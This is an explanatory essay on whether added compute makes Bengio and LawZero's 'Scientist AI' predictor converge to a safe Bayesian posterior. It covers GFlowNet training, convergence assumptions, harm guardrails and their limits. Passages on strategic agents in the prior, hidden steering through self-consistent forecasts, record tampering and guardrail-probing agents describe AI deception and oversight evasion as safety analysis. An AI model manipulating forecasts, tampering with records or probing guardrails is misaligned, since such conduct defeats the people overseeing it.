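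Conversely, a method for matching a posterior can be a form of reinforcement learning. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped develop, build objects step by step so that each finished object x appears with probability proportional to a given score, R(x). If the objects are hypotheses and R is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* that learning to sample objects in proportion to their reward R(x) is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping choices varied. The bonus must have a weight of exactly 1, and the agent receives log R(x) for the finished object and a correction at each earlier step. The corrections matter when the agent can build the same object in several ways. Without them, a molecule with six assembly orders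 would appear six times too often relative to a molecule with only one.

With these rewards, the agent's expected total, including the bonus, equals log Z minus the KL divergence between its behavior and the target, so maximizing that total means matching the target. In tests on grids, molecules and strings of bits, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm often matched or outperformed specialized GFlowNet methods. The theorem assumes a fixed rule for sharing credit among the ways of building an object, but some GFlowNets learn that rule. The theorem also applies only to GFlowNets, and LawZero could build its objective J without them.

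### What separates the two designs

If matching a posterior can be reinforcement learning, the Scientist AI's safety cannot come from avoiding reinforcement learning. In a new version of the café example, the model starts at the prior, 10% "closed" and 90% "open", with β = 1. The reward for each answer is the logarithm of its likelihood given the dark windows, which is log 0.95 for "closed" and log 0.05 for "open". The optimum is then 68% "closed", which is exactly the posterior. The same formula produced 78% "open" for the hopeful rater. It gives the right answer here because the reward comes from the evidence.

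The dark windows were there before the model answered, so its answer can't change them. The rater awards points afterward, based on their reaction to the answer. A model can earn more points by being persuasive, and a sufficiently capable agent might earn more by taking over the channel that delivers them. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions. LawZero later developed this idea into consequence-invariant training.

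Reward training moves a model toward the responses that score highest. These may be unlike any that the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores are least reliable for the responses that optimization favors. A predictor's target, by contrast, is determined by its prior and data, though that target may still be wrong.

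## How added compute brings a predictor closer to the posterior

No computer can weigh every possible explanation of a large dataset, so Bengio and colleagues proposed amortized inference in their 2025 research plan. Developers do most of the calculation once, by training a neural network that then gives quick, approximate answers. They can use extra compute either to train the network or to produce each answer.

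### Compute spent on training

Extra compute during training allows a larger network, more training steps, or both. In each step, the network proposes a hypothesis, and a program multiplies the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood to get a score. If the network's probability for the hypothesis is inconsistent with the score, training adjusts the weights slightly. This needs no new observations, because the program can score any number of hypotheses against the same data. In 2024, Bengio listed this as one of the method's attractions and wrote that more computation could, in principle, reduce the training errors to zero.

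In the 2025 plan, the inference machine learns partly from examples that the world model simulates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. A program that has the rules can play against itself for as long as its developers can pay for the compute, whereas one that imitates experts runs out of recorded games. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of Go are known exactly, while a Scientist AI has to learn its world model. Simulated examples bring the inference machine closer to the world model, which brings it closer to the posterior only if the world model is already accurate.

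Limited compute can also distort the scores. The equations of quantum physics are short, which gives them a high prior, but working out what they imply for a large molecule takes too much compute. A network that estimates those implications badly will underestimate how well the equations fit the data and will favor a chemical theory whose predictions take less compute. Bengio and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since human scientists also use different theories at different scales. Still, for the network to approach the posterior, the scores have to become more accurate and the network has to match them more closely.

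They also acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only in particular domains, and only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems to handle.

### Compute spent on each answer

Suppose a commuter's train is late. Trains are late 10% of the time in normal service and 40% of the time during engineering works. The commuter's priors are 0.8 for normal service and 0.2 for works. The scores are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. They add up to 0.16, so the posterior is 0.5 for each hypothesis. The probability that the next train will also be late is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

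With many hypotheses, a predictor can't add up every term like this. Instead, the Explainer samples explanations, and the system averages the answers that follow from them. In the train example, a single sample gives either 0.1 or 0.4, which is off by 0.15. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so with 100 samples it falls to 0.015.

Now suppose the network is poorly trained and gives normal service a probability of 0.9. With more samples, the average settles at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. Sampling removes the random error but not the error in the network's probabilities, so the user gets a precise but wrong answer.

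Compute at run time can also reduce that second error if the system uses it to check explanations against the evidence. Bengio suggested in 2024 that the network could continue training when given a difficult question, much as the Go program AlphaGo refines its initial evaluation by searching through possible sequences of moves. The 2025 plan adds a defense for when an attacker has found a question that the guardrail gets wrong. The system could generate explanations that target that weakness and revise its estimate before answering.

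### Data moves the target

If the next train is also late, the scores become 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 for normal service and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 for works, assuming that one delay doesn't make another more likely under either hypothesis. The second delay lowers the posterior for normal service from 0.5 to 0.2. More compute would have moved the poorly trained network's estimate from 0.9 toward the earlier posterior of 0.5. A network that had reached 0.5 exactly would now be 0.3 too high until developers retrained it.

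Bengio and colleagues use the term computational uncertainty for doubt that more calculation could remove. For example, mathematics already determines whether the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is 7. A predictor with no time to calculate should give this a probability of 10%, and more compute should move its answer to 0% or 100%. The commuter's doubt after one late train is different because only new data can remove it.

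The 2025 plan describes scaling as "only limited by computation, not by data" because a network trained toward a posterior can keep approaching it with the data it already has, while a network that imitates human answers eventually runs short of them. Bengio and colleagues add that better data would still reveal aspects of the world that the posterior leaves uncertain.

### A training objective in numbers

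The 2026 safety case sets requirements for the training objective J without giving a formula. Generative flow networks, the samplers that Bengio helped develop, already have objectives with the right kind of optimum. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced one of the most widely used. For a hypothesis h that the network writes out from left to right, the error is

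error(h) = (log [Z q(h) / (P(h) P(D | h))])².

Here q(h) is the probability that the network produces h, and Z is the network's running estimate of the total score, which is 0.16 in the train example. The formula compares the share of the total that the network assigns to h with h's score.

If the network that gives 0.9 to normal service and 0.1 to works has the correct Z, 0.16, then Z q(h) for normal service is 0.144, which is 1.8 times the score of 0.08. The error is the squared logarithm of 1.8, about 0.35. For works, Z q(h) is 0.016, a fifth of the score, and the error is about 2.59, so the formula penalizes the underrated hypothesis much more heavily. Both errors are zero only if Z q(h) equals 0.08 for each hypothesis. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, that happens only when Z is 0.16 and each probability is 0.5, which is the posterior.

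Whitammer and colleagues prove, for the general case, that if the error is zero for every object the network can build, the network produces each object with a probability proportional to its score. Minimizing the average error in training can achieve this only if the training examples come from a source that can produce every object.

Only one set of probabilities is optimal, but several networks may produce it. A network that can assemble the same object in different orders also needs a rule for sharing credit among those orders. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that if the rule is fixed, only one way of building objects minimizes the error, but if training also adjusts the rule, many ways minimize it and all give the same final probabilities. Whitammer and colleagues found that networks with an adjustable rule learned much faster on a 64-by-64 grid,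 perhaps because training could converge on whichever solution was nearest. LawZero's requirement concerns only the answers, so it permits either a fixed or an adjustable rule.

On small problems, researchers can measure convergence directly. Whitammer and colleagues used two grids with 4,096 possible objects each and measured how far the network's recent outputs were from the correct distribution. Every version of the GFlowNet they tried settled at the same minimum distance. They could not make that comparison in a task with about 10^16 possible molecules, so they checked whether the network gave higher probabilities to higher-scoring molecules in a held-out set. A Scientist AI would have the same limitation, because nobody could list the correct posterior to compare with its output.

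### Whether training finds the optimum

Training corrects errors only on the hypotheses that it samples, and a network left to itself mostly samples the hypotheses it already favors. If the network in the train example happened to sample only normal service, it could remove the error there by lowering Z from 0.16 to about 0.089, while its probability stayed at 0.9. Even with occasional samples of the other hypothesis, the average error can be a poor guide. The following figures give the average over the network's own samples, with Z set to the value that fits them best:

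| Probability given to normal service | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The average error is zero only when the network matches the posterior. But a network that gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.999 has a much lower average error than one that gives it 0.9, even though it is further from the posterior, because it almost never samples the hypothesis that it gets badly wrong.

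Training can lower such an average by correcting the errors or by shifting the sampling away from them, as Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*. Standard training prevents the shift by treating the sampling probabilities as fixed within each step. For an idealized setting with finitely many ways of building objects and exact averages, the paper proves that the target is the only point with every probability above zero where standard training can settle. Two other methods can settle on wrong answers. One makes whatever small changes lower the average error fastest, and the other pushes the network to sample more wherever its errors are large, whether its probabilities there are too high or too low. The paper's own method adds this push only where the probability is too low, and it converged faster than standard training in the paper's tests.

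Standard training moves the network toward the right answer in this simple setting, but it may take a long time. In the train example, the average update to the network's log-odds is nearly 30 times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.9. More random sampling doesn't necessarily solve this. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates how a GFlowNet with random exploration may keep sampling a region it already fits well while misrepresenting others.

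Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, derive an actual rate. They measure the distance from the target by the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. After T training steps, its expected value is at most of the order of

ε̄ + 1/√T.

Halving the second term takes four times as many steps. The first term, ε̄, comes from the form of the network. It bounds the part of the error that small adjustments to the weights can't reveal, and further steps don't reduce it. It is zero if the network is a plain table with a separate entry for every value, but no table could hold every statement in natural language. A larger network might have a smaller ε̄, but the result doesn't show by how much. More compute for training therefore has to mean a suitable network as well as more steps.

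The rate also depends on coverage, meaning how often training samples the hypotheses on which the network is wrong. For each hypothesis, Hu and colleagues divide its share of the disagreement between network and target by its share of the training samples, and their bound depends on the largest of these ratios. In the train example, the largest ratio is 5 for a network at 0.9 that trains on its own samples, and 500 for one at 0.999. Their rate requires this ratio to stay below a fixed limit throughout training. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) analyzes somewhat different objectives and also finds that more samples are needed as the mismatch between sampling and target grows. It finds that halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed.

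These results cover networks that sample objects in proportion to a known score. They make it plausible that a well-designed J could have a similar rate, but they don't give a figure for a Scientist AI.

### What the safety case assumes about convergence

Bengio and colleagues require that J be zero only at P_n. They also require any series of predictors whose J approaches its minimum to approach the posterior on every question. These conditions on the objective don't guarantee that a training run will drive J to its minimum, which depends on the network, the sampling and the number of steps.

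The safety case fills this gap with Assumption 4.13, the convergence assumption described earlier. Under this assumption, the share of questions in actual use on which Q_t differs from P_n by more than δ_t shrinks to zero, and so does δ_t. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability.

Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that added compute brings the predictor closer to the posterior. In a later proof, they note that P_n is the only target with zero loss and then write that the predictor approaches P_n "with enough computation", but being the only zero-loss target doesn't imply that the predictor will approach it. The assumption also measures compute in training steps, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the posterior however many steps it takes. They leave measuring the gap between predictor and posterior at a given compute budget to future work.

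Under this assumption, confident errors become rare (Proposition 4.14). A predictor is epistemically cautious if it is seldom much more certain than the posterior. Suppose the designers set the tolerance ρ at 2%. A failure is then a question on which the predictor gives a probability below 1% while the posterior gives more than 2%, or above 99% while the posterior gives less than 98%. In either case, the two differ by more than one percentage point. Once δ_t falls below one point, every failure is therefore among the questions where the gap exceeds δ_t. The share of those questions shrinks to zero, so the share of failures does too.

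The proof is correct, and it is short because the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The proposition restates convergence in terms that matter for a guardrail, whose worst mistake is to be sure that a harmful action is harmless, but it gives no independent reason to expect convergence. Bengio and colleagues also note that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. They compare these questions to new experiments that overturn a well-established theory.

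### From accurate answers to a safe deployment

The limit result in the safety case's first appendix moves from accuracy to safety. Write γ_Q for the predictor Q behind its guardrail. As Q_t approaches P_n, the argument goes, γ_{Q_t} approaches γ_{P_n}. If the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail, which is a separate assumption, then

lim a_H(γ_{Q_t}) = a_H(γ_{P_n}) ≤ A_safe.

As before, a_H is the amount by which a whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harm H, and A_safe is the largest increase the designers will accept. The conclusion is about the combined effects of a long series of answers, whereas Assumption 4.13 is about the share of questions with large errors.

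That share weights questions by how often they occur, regardless of how much damage a wrong answer could do. Suppose the predictor misses the margin on one question in a million. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would give about 100 answers outside the margin daily. To be sure of keeping the chance of even one below 1% over a billion questions, developers would need the share to fall to one in 100 billion. The assumption implies that the share will eventually fall that far, but without a rate nobody can tell when.

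The assumption also treats the mix of questions as fixed. An AI agent that searches for actions the guardrail wrongly approves would change the mix, and would change it again after each improvement to the predictor. Questions that almost never arise in ordinary use could then make up much of the mix. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the safety case.

A further difficulty is that Assumption 4.13 measures error as a difference between probabilities, while the guardrail compares odds. Suppose the posterior gives a 0.01% chance of harm if the system withholds an answer and a 0.1% chance if the system releases it, a tenfold increase in the odds. A predictor that returns 0.01% in both cases shows no increase, yet its error is at most 0.09 percentage points. For severe but unlikely harms, the guardrail is reliable only if δ_t is small compared with the probability of harm.

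The guardrail's sharp threshold can cause a failure that no amount of training removes. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the odds of harm tenfold or more, and that for one question the increase under the posterior is exactly tenfold. The ideal guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor in training might estimate the increase at 9.9, then 9.99, then 9.999. Its error shrinks toward zero, but a guardrail that relies on it releases the answer every time. If that one release is enough to push the deployment past A_safe, the limit result fails. Bengio and colleagues make an exception for exact ties elsewhere in the paper, when they discuss statements such as "the posterior is below 10%", but not in the limit result. Exact ties should be uncommon. Near-ties are a more practical concern, because the closer a case is to the threshold, the more compute the predictor needs to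 get it right.

The argument does work under stricter conditions: the deployment has a fixed length, its questions come from the assumed mix, that mix includes the guardrail's own questions about harm, and no case sits on the threshold. The probability that the trained predictor makes the same release decisions as the posterior then approaches 1 as compute grows. The released numbers will still differ slightly from the posterior's, but this is harmless unless a small difference changes what people do, as it might for a user who acts only when the predictor gives at least 50%.

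Developers can also deal with ties by adding a margin, which Bengio and colleagues recommend for any decision that depends on a threshold. A guardrail that withholds answers for increases of eightfold or more would eventually catch the tenfold case. However, developers need an estimate of δ_t to choose the margin, and the limit result assumes that the original guardrail is safe, not the more cautious one. Withholding more answers usually reduces harm, but can increase it if one of those answers explains how to treat a poisoning.

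## Whether the exact posterior is itself safe

If training succeeds completely, the predictor gives the exact posterior answer to every question. Whether the system is safe then depends on the prior, the data, and what people do with the answers.

### Why the posterior has no agenda

Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely can announce 60% to keep people at home. This requires a policy for reporting beliefs as well as the belief itself. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it has no such policy. Its answer is its probability, with no later step in which a motive could change it.

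In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues argued that agency can't emerge because the training objective is fixed and has a single solution. As a further safeguard, developers can ask the Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that its forecasts don't take their own effects into account.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a formal test of indifference. Take any relabeling σ that swaps possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor passes if

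Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabeling. The posterior passes because the dataset lies in the past, where σ changes nothing, and the prior treats the swapped futures alike. But the test is only as neutral as the prior. If the prior favors one future over another, no relabeling exchanges the two, and the test doesn't apply to them. A predictor that answers 50% to everything also passes, so indifference doesn't imply any ability to recognize danger.

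### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail requires the real probability of harm, which is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on this probability that a system could calculate from the posterior.

The risk averaged over theories can be lower than the real risk. In the earlier pesticide example, a 10% posterior for the harmful theory gave an average risk of 2%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would therefore approve the spraying, even though the real risk is 20% if that theory is true.

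The 2024 paper's first rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted probability of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0 and 0.02, so the guardrail uses the harmful theory's 20% and blocks the spraying. To see when this is guaranteed to work, write w for a theory's posterior probability and h for its predicted probability of harm, with w\* and h\* for the true theory. The selected theory satisfies w h ≥ w\* h\*. If the true theory has the highest posterior, then w\* ≥ w, and therefore h ≥ h\*. The selected theory's risk is at least as high as the real one. (If the harmful pesticide theory is true, it doesn't have the highest posterior, so the rule gets the right answer without a guarantee.)

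The proof assumes that the true theory is on a countable list of theories and has a prior above zero, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior and keeps it, but the result doesn't establish how much data this takes.

An AI agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. A second result drops that assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail can therefore keep a set of plausible theories that very probably includes the true one. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. If κ is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior,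 then with probability at least 1 − δ,

real probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set,

at every moment and for every proposed action.

This protection can rule out most actions. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want 95% confidence, κ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of about 1 in 20,000 can be enough to block an action. If the true theory instead takes 100 bits to write down and each bit halves the prior, κ must be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and few actions would look safe under every theory in the set.

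More data tightens the bound. When observations are independent, each one raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's, on average by the KL divergence between their predictions. If that divergence is 0.1, a hundred observations typically favor the true theory by a factor of about 22,000. With a fixed dataset, the exact bound doesn't change. More compute only helps the system calculate it, and Bengio and colleagues expect finding the set of plausible theories to be much harder than estimating the posterior alone. LawZero's 2026 guardrail uses averaged probabilities of harm, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

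### The exploding bandit

The 2024 paper tests these rules in a small game, a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent knows. The agent doesn't know which features count toward the reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds random noise. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the expected average reward of the best lever. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent tends to choose levers that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues designed the game this way to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

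They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at various limits on the risk of a single pull. One guardrail had access to the hidden list, one used the posterior average, and two used the cautious rules. With strict limits, the agent never died under the posterior average. With looser limits it died often, and it generally earned less than under the guardrail with the hidden list. A computer can update the posterior exactly for only 1,024 theories, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain these deaths.

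The guardrail based on a set of theories was very sensitive to κ. With κ near 0, it rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With κ near 1, it rejected few pulls and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior average. The rule that selects a single theory was about as restrictive as the set-based guardrail with a low κ, although the game violates the rule's assumptions.

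In this game, each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee holds with 90% confidence only if κ is below about 0.0001, and at such low values the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At higher values, its estimates exceeded the real risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer levers. For levers with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when κ was high.

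### A wrong prior or a missing truth

Suppose the pesticide poisons the water with probability 50% in drought years, which are one year in ten, and never in other years. If no theory on the list mentions the weather, the best available theory gives a constant risk of 5% a year. A guardrail with a 10% threshold then approves spraying during a drought, when the real risk is 50%. More observations only concentrate the posterior on the 5% theory. More compute brings the predictor's estimate closer to 5%, and can remove the accidental protection that false theories of harm provide. The 2024 bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the true theory is on the list.

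Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI's list of hypotheses would leave out very little. The hypotheses are causal models written as programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. The concern then becomes that the true theory may start with too little probability, because the prior they suggest falls exponentially with program length. Suppose the drought theory is 100 bits longer than its rival and so starts 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. If each observation raises the natural log of its odds relative to its rival by 0.1, about 700 observations make up the difference. If the data include no droughts, the observations may never be enough, so the reply is weaker for unprecedented hazards than for familiar ones.

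No amount of ordinary data can distinguish some theories. The 2024 paper compares a theory in which a variable means "harm occurred" with one in which it means "someone recorded harm". While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favor the second theory, which is the wrong one. If κ is small enough, the set of plausible theories includes both, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory also counts tampering as harm. A guardrail that averages over theories has this protection only in proportion to the first theory's weight.

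A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues thought that such ambiguities undermine the argument from a single solution. They argued that a superintelligent system could choose one of several world models that fit the data and answer every question consistently with it, and people couldn't detect the choice. An exact posterior averages over the models according to their weights instead of choosing one. But the weights depend partly on the prior, so whoever designs the prior can still favor some models over others. The 2026 safety case requires a neutral prior and excludes priors or datasets that someone has engineered to cause harm.

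### Strategic agents among the hypotheses

The prior may also favor hypotheses that contain agents with plans. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior is an idealized prior over all computer programs that gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe produce output that matched that person's observations for years, and change the predictions at a crucial moment to serve their own ends.

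An honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and the point in the universe where the data come from. The beings could concentrate on places where predictions matter most, which might make the strategic hypothesis shorter than the honest one. If it were ten bits shorter, its prior probability would be 1,024 times as high. That ratio would hold as long as the two hypotheses made the same predictions, so more data wouldn't help before the betrayal. If an action then had a real 20% risk of disaster and the strategic hypothesis put the risk at zero, the posterior average risk would be about 0.02%.

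More compute could reduce safety in this case. A weak predictor can't work out what beings in a simulated universe would do, so it is unlikely to give them much influence over its predictions. A predictor that exactly matches the posterior reproduces whatever influence they have on it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that under a broad prior, mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan should occupy only a small part of the space of models. This is less reassuring for a prior based on length, where one short program can outweigh many long ones. They also argue that a predictor that gives too much weight to a hidden malicious agent must make a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. But they measure those errors against the posterior, so if the posterior itself favors the malicious hypothesis, a predictor that matches it makes no errors and J is zero.

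The cautious set from 2024 is a better defense in principle. The guardrail uses the highest risk given by any theory in the set, so as long as the true theory is included, a malicious hypothesis can cause false alarms but can't make the guardrail underestimate a danger. Christiano's scenario is speculative, since nobody can calculate which short programs contain such beings, and LawZero's prior over causal models needn't behave like the universal prior. Still, a proof that the posterior has no preferences doesn't rule out that its hypotheses contain agents with preferences.

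### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a bank has a 25% chance of failing if a forecasting system stays silent. If the system publishes a figure below 20%, depositors relax and the chance falls to 5%. If it publishes 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Publishing 25%, the correct answer for a world without the forecast, therefore makes failure very likely. A published figure q is self-consistent if it stays correct after people react to it:

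q = Q(bank fails | the system publishes q).

Both 5% and 90% satisfy this condition, and the evidence can't decide between them.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in training by treating a published forecast as an outside intervention. The predictor learns what would happen if each possible q were published, and that question has a single posterior answer for each q. The scaffold chooses q and must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Here it would publish 5%, which protects the bank, but it would then have selected an output for its consequences, as an agent does. The advantage is that people can read the rule and object to it.

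Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and use it otherwise. The actual chance is 20% when they avoid the road and 80% when they use it, so any published forecast is wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50%, off by 30 points.

Asking about a world that the system doesn't influence, as suggested in 2025, gives a 25% chance that the bank fails, and publishing that answer leads to the run on deposits. The guardrail should catch this, since publishing raises the odds of failure 27-fold compared with silence. The LessWrong commenter worried instead that such questions stop working if AI systems collude.

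Self-consistent forecasts could also let a system steer the world without making a bad prediction. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. It moves up with whatever probability the system announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden preference for 5 could steer the counter there by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. The relabeling test rules this out, because swapping up and down turns a preference for 5 into a preference for −5, and a predictor that passes must treat the two alike. A preference for 0 stays the same after the swap, so the test allows it.

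More compute helps the system predict more accurately how people will react to a forecast, and can reveal self-consistent forecasts that a weaker predictor would miss. It doesn't determine which of those forecasts to publish. It may also increase the system's influence, because people have more reason to act on forecasts that are usually right.

### Predictions used as moves

The same LessWrong commenter also disputed the 2025 plan's distinction between a goal-directed chess program and a classifier without preferences, arguing that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the highest-rated move, the classifier has become a chess player, although only the label on its output has changed.

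One respondent, who distinguished their own argument from Bengio's, attributed the difference to training. At one extreme, developers reward a system for a company's stock price over several years while it acts and observes many times a second. Reinforcement learning of current language models is less extreme, with shorter tasks and less close interaction with the world. At the other extreme, the objective depends directly on the system's outputs, not on their effects. The respondent thought the first kind of training almost guarantees a powerful agent, while the last is much less likely to produce one, though it could do so by accident.

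Another reply in the discussion offered a sharper criterion, that an agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them because it chooses them to cause an outcome. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, gives the same answer however people plan to use it. Suppose a chess player announces that they will play the lowest-rated move. A system that chose its ratings to win the game would reverse them, while a classifier would leave them unchanged. By this criterion the posterior is not an agent, at least when its answers don't affect what they describe.

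The commenter's objection still holds for the predictor and user together. Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency and optimization, gives the example of decision transformers, which are predictive models trained on records of agents' behavior, such as Atari games. A developer specifies that the player eventually wins, and the model predicts the player's next action. Carrying out these predictions produces a fairly competent player with fixed beliefs and no reward function. This player can mistake correlation for causation and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. Bengio and colleagues accept that a complete system can be agentic even when its predictor isn't, and deliberately converting a predictor into an agent is a separate danger.

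More compute improves the moves of a user who follows the predictor's answers, without giving the predictor an interest in the outcome. Whether that is safer depends on the game. Another participant in the discussion raised a less direct problem. Agency is useful, so a system without it may need more compute to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer, and the additional compute may bring some agency back. The participant thought experiments might be needed to measure the net effect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further, claiming that enough intelligence can trivially lead to both goal-directedness and the means to act. If intelligence means accurate prediction, the exact posterior is a counterexample to the claim about goal-directedness, but a trained network that only approximates the posterior may not be.

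### Acceptable answers that add up

In the bandit experiment, even the guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when the allowed risk was 10% per pull. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of death. At 1% per pull, the chance would still be 22%.

LawZero's guardrail has a similar weakness. Suppose a safe has a ten-digit code, a thief has one guess, and the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the odds of a theft twentyfold or more. Revealing the first digit raises the thief's chance from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, a tenfold increase, so the guardrail allows it. It allows the next eight digits for the same reason and blocks only the last. By then the thief has a 1 in 10 chance, and the odds of a theft have risen about a billionfold. Giving the guardrail a memory of earlier answers doesn't help, because it compares each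 new answer only with giving no further answers.

The 2026 safety case therefore has to assume that the posterior, used with its guardrail, is safe over the whole deployment, a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe. Bengio and colleagues call this condition guardrail adequacy and say it doesn't follow from the rule for single answers. They suggest dividing the total permitted increase in the odds among a limited number of answers, equally or through a running budget. If ten answers together may raise the odds at most twentyfold, and the increases multiply, an equal split lets each answer raise them by about 35%. At that limit, the guardrail withholds every digit. For a million answers, the limit is about 0.0003% each.

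More compute helps the predictor measure such small increases, but it doesn't make a badly designed budget safe. Checking the condition wouldn't show whether a deployment is safe in the real world either, because a_H is the posterior's estimate of the increase in harm. In the drought example, the posterior puts the risk of spraying at 5% when it is really 50%, so a deployment that permits the spraying can satisfy guardrail adequacy and still poison the water. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

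## Errors that remain when compute is finite

Even if the posterior accounts for every relevant hazard, it does not protect against those the trained predictor misses. Training has to stop somewhere, and the remaining errors differ in how much damage they can do and how easily developers can find them.

### Three kinds of error

In his 2024 post, Bengio sorted these errors into three groups:

- Missing hypotheses have a high probability under the posterior, but the network gives them almost none.
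- Spurious hypotheses look plausible to the network, although the evidence doesn't support them.
- Inexact probabilities occur when the network has the right hypotheses but slightly wrong numbers for them.

Suppose a factory wants to switch to a new coolant. The posterior assigns 60% to the theory that the coolant is harmless and 40% to the theory that it corrodes the valves. If it corrodes the valves, the chance of a toxic leak is 50%. A guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 5%. The spurious theory in the table is that the coolant is certain to explode.

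| | Weight of corrosion theory | Weight of explosion theory | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 40% | 0% | 20% | Block |
| Inexact probabilities | 38% | 0% | 19% | Block |
| Spurious hypothesis | 36% | 10% | 28% | Block |
| Missing hypothesis | 0.01% | 0% | 0.005% | Approve |

Inexact probabilities are the easiest errors to correct, because the network generates both theories often and training can measure its error on each. Training usually detects a spurious theory too, because the network generates it and training can then measure how badly it fits the data. But a theory with a probability of 0.01% comes up only about once in 10,000 samples, and one with a probability of one in a billion might never come up. Training would correct the network quickly if it ever scored the corrosion theory, but nothing in the network's samples indicates that the theory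 exists.

Bengio found spurious theories less worrying because, under his 2024 rule, a theory that wrongly predicts harm only makes the guardrail too cautious. But LawZero's later guardrail averages over theories, so one that wrongly predicts safety can also make it too permissive. If the network assigned 80% probability to a mistaken theory that the coolant protects the valves, and scaled down the other theories in proportion, the corrosion theory would fall to 8%. The predicted risk would be 4%, and the guardrail would approve the switch.

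### How an average hides rare errors

Developers could hope to notice a missing hypothesis in the training objective, since it makes some answers badly wrong. Suppose the objective penalizes each answer by its KL divergence from the posterior, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the posterior gives 0.5 and the predictor gives 0.01, the penalty is

0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats.

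A penalty of about 1.6 nats on a single question is severe. A predictor that answered 0.4 on an even-odds question would incur a penalty of only about 0.02 nats. But if the severe error affects ten questions in a million, it raises the average penalty by only 0.000016 nats. A predictor that was wrong by 0.3 percentage points on a million even-odds questions would have about the same average penalty, and its errors would hardly ever change a decision.

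Random testing is also unlikely to find the ten questions. Developers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of including even one of them. The ten errors might also share a cause, since a network without the corrosion theory would underestimate the danger in every question about the coolant.

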